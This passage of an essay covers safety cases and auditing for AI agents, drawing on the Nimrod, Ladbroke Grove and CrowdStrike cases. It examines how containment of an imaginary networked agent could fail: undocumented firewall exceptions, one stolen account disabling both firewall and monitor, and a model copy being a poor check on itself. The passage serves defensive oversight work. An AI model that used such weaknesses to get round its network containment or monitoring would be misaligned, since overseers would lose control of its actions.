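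A required process also has a weakness, because nobody can write rules for a hazard they have not thought of. Replying to Leveson, Wilkinson defends the safety cases that Britain required of offshore oil companies after the Piper Alpha disaster, arguing that rule-making could never have kept up with changes in technology. This argument seems even stronger for AI, which is changing faster than oil platforms did.

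There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 paper in favor of better safety cases, so this concern comes from a supporter of the method.

The Nimrod accident is weaker evidence against safety cases than it might seem. The aircraft's design flaws were introduced between 1969 and 1989, and the military did not require a safety case until 2002, so the safety case did not create the danger. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he still called safety cases "invaluable". But he also said that they had given people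 a false sense of security, a harm that would not have occurred without them.

One way to counter the bias is to have someone argue the opposite. Barrett and colleagues wrote three "counter-cases" against Google DeepMind's argument, contending in one that it relied too much on human oversight. Feakins and colleagues are skeptical of a similar idea, that regulators should review a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They write that the British Ministry of Defence, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave used the term differently, as a new name for safety cases, to remind people to manage risk instead of assuming safety. Sujan (2016) similarly suggests that hospitals use safety cases to set out risks rather than to show regulators that the risks are acceptable.

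NASA (2016) reviewed proposed methods for putting a number on confidence and found little evidence that they give trustworthy results. Barrett and colleagues tried weighing the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation. This made them examine it more carefully, but they did not find the results directly useful.

### What an auditor should do

An auditor should rerun any proof with every part of the check turned on, but should spend more time on the assumptions. Assumptions about the physical world need measurements, inspections or historical evidence. Google DeepMind, for example, based an argument on the assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents in response. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain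 alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen.

Tests should cover the whole system, because many faults occur where verified and unverified parts meet. Bhargavan of Cryspen writes that manual review and testing are as essential for verified libraries as for unverified ones. For an AI system, this means testing the model with the tools, memory and permissions it will have when deployed. The auditor of the imaginary agent should check for forbidden connections from inside the installed virtual machine, not just test a copy of the firewall in a laboratory.

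Diagrams leave out connections, and staff make exceptions to get their work done, so the auditor has to scan the real network and talk to the people who use it. Someone who works with the agent every day may know about a temporary firewall exception that isn't documented. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that safety audits had "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. According to Haddon-Cave, nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

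To find common causes, the auditor can take each pair of safeguards and ask what single event, such as a power failure, a bad update or one administrator's mistake, could disable both. If the same account controls the firewall and the network monitor, anyone who steals its password can turn off both. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems can produce more work than people can realistically review, and that they are more likely than human employees to make the same mistake at the same time. A second copy of a model may therefore be a poor check on the first.

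The next task is to add a safeguard that does not share the main argument's assumptions. The Nimrod had no fire suppression system in the bay where fuel could meet hot pipes, and its safety case did not address this. Such a system might have helped regardless of what caused the leak. For the agent, a separate device on the network cable could cut the connection when it detects forbidden traffic. The device would not depend on the firewall or the virtual machine, but it would only work if someone had found every cable. The auditor should also ask what would happen if the device cut the connection by mistake.

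Staff should then rehearse the event that the guarantee rules out. They need to know who may shut the agent down, which records to save and whom to warn. An unannounced drill can show how long these steps take. Staff also need a rule against dismissing a failure report by citing the guarantee, as AECL did when the Yakima hospital asked about a burn.

The auditor should compare every public statement with the technical result that supports it, because people tend to drop a claim's conditions when they repeat it. Succinct's announcement about SP1 used the word "correctness" when the theorems concerned only soundness. Gunton recommends that new reviewers and an AI system check such claims before a company publishes them. The wording may soon have legal consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that new laws increasingly use AI companies' published safety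 frameworks to hold the companies accountable.

### Who should audit, and what they should see

An auditor can be formally independent and still not check the work. According to the review, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports.

The people who run a system should write its guarantee, and outsiders should try to refute it. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces or their regulator, not manufacturers, to write safety cases. Developers usually write the safety cases for frontier AI, which makes sense when they use a model in-house. But a hospital that buys an agent should write its own guarantee, with the developer's help, because the developer doesn't know the hospital's network or staff.

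Auditors need time. Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four months of work for one person. That was enough time for only one round of comments, and they spent some of it reconstructing information that Google DeepMind had not published. A company in a hurry to release a model may not want to wait that long, so bringing auditors in during development would help.

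They also need access to:

- the purpose of the safety case and the decision it supports
- descriptions of the system and of where people will use it
- the analysis of how harm could occur
- the evidence, and the developer's view of which parts are weakest

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, to avoid being influenced by it. They accept that some evidence must stay confidential, but they want the developer to state that this evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

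Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Restrictions on publishing make this worse. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators who test a model before its release may work under confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards, the reports it releases with its models. An auditor should be able to publish, without the company's approval, its conclusion, the scope of the audit and a list of what the company withheld. The company could still ask the auditor to delay publication or remove details that would help an attacker.

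An auditor hired by a developer also has a reason to keep the developer happy. Auditors may also benefit from recommendations to do more auditing. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked audit protocols for AI companies seventh among their priorities, two places above formal verification. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security assessments. The recommendation may still be right, but this is a reason to publish who paid for an audit along with its results.

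### Incomplete lists and unread caveats

No list of assumptions is ever complete. Bentley did not list the size of integers, and researchers who modeled Java left out null. seL4's developers acknowledge that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

An incomplete list of assumptions is still useful, because readers can point out what is missing. Two auditors working separately can also estimate how many are missing. Suppose one finds 12 assumptions, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second auditor found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If the second auditor's 10 are also two thirds of all the assumptions, there are about 15 in total. Together the auditors found 14, so about one is missing. More could be missing, since both auditors may overlook the same obscure assumptions.

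For the assumptions that nobody finds, the company has to rely on the separate safeguard, the network monitor and the rehearsed response. None of these requires knowing in advance which assumption will fail.

People also don't read long caveats. BAE's reports listed the Nimrod's open hazards, but the ministry's team had not read the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave complained that authors made safety cases long to give them a "thud factor" and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He wanted safety cases to be succinct and easy to understand, with most of the detail kept elsewhere.

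The company with the imaginary agent could put the tables on one page, keep the evidence in a separate file and use this as its public statement:

> Release 4.2 of the agent cannot exchange network messages with computers outside the company, provided the five assumptions on the next page hold. Staff can still take the agent's work outside the company. This guarantee is valid until March 1.

Without the sentence about staff, many readers would assume that nothing the agent writes can leave the company. Each team needs to study only the assumptions it is responsible for. The company could also ask a few users what the guarantee leaves out, and rewrite the statement if they don't know.

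A short summary can still hide problems. The Nimrod Review found that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained open, and had given the impression that the work was finished. The summary should therefore include the number of unchecked assumptions, even if it is zero.
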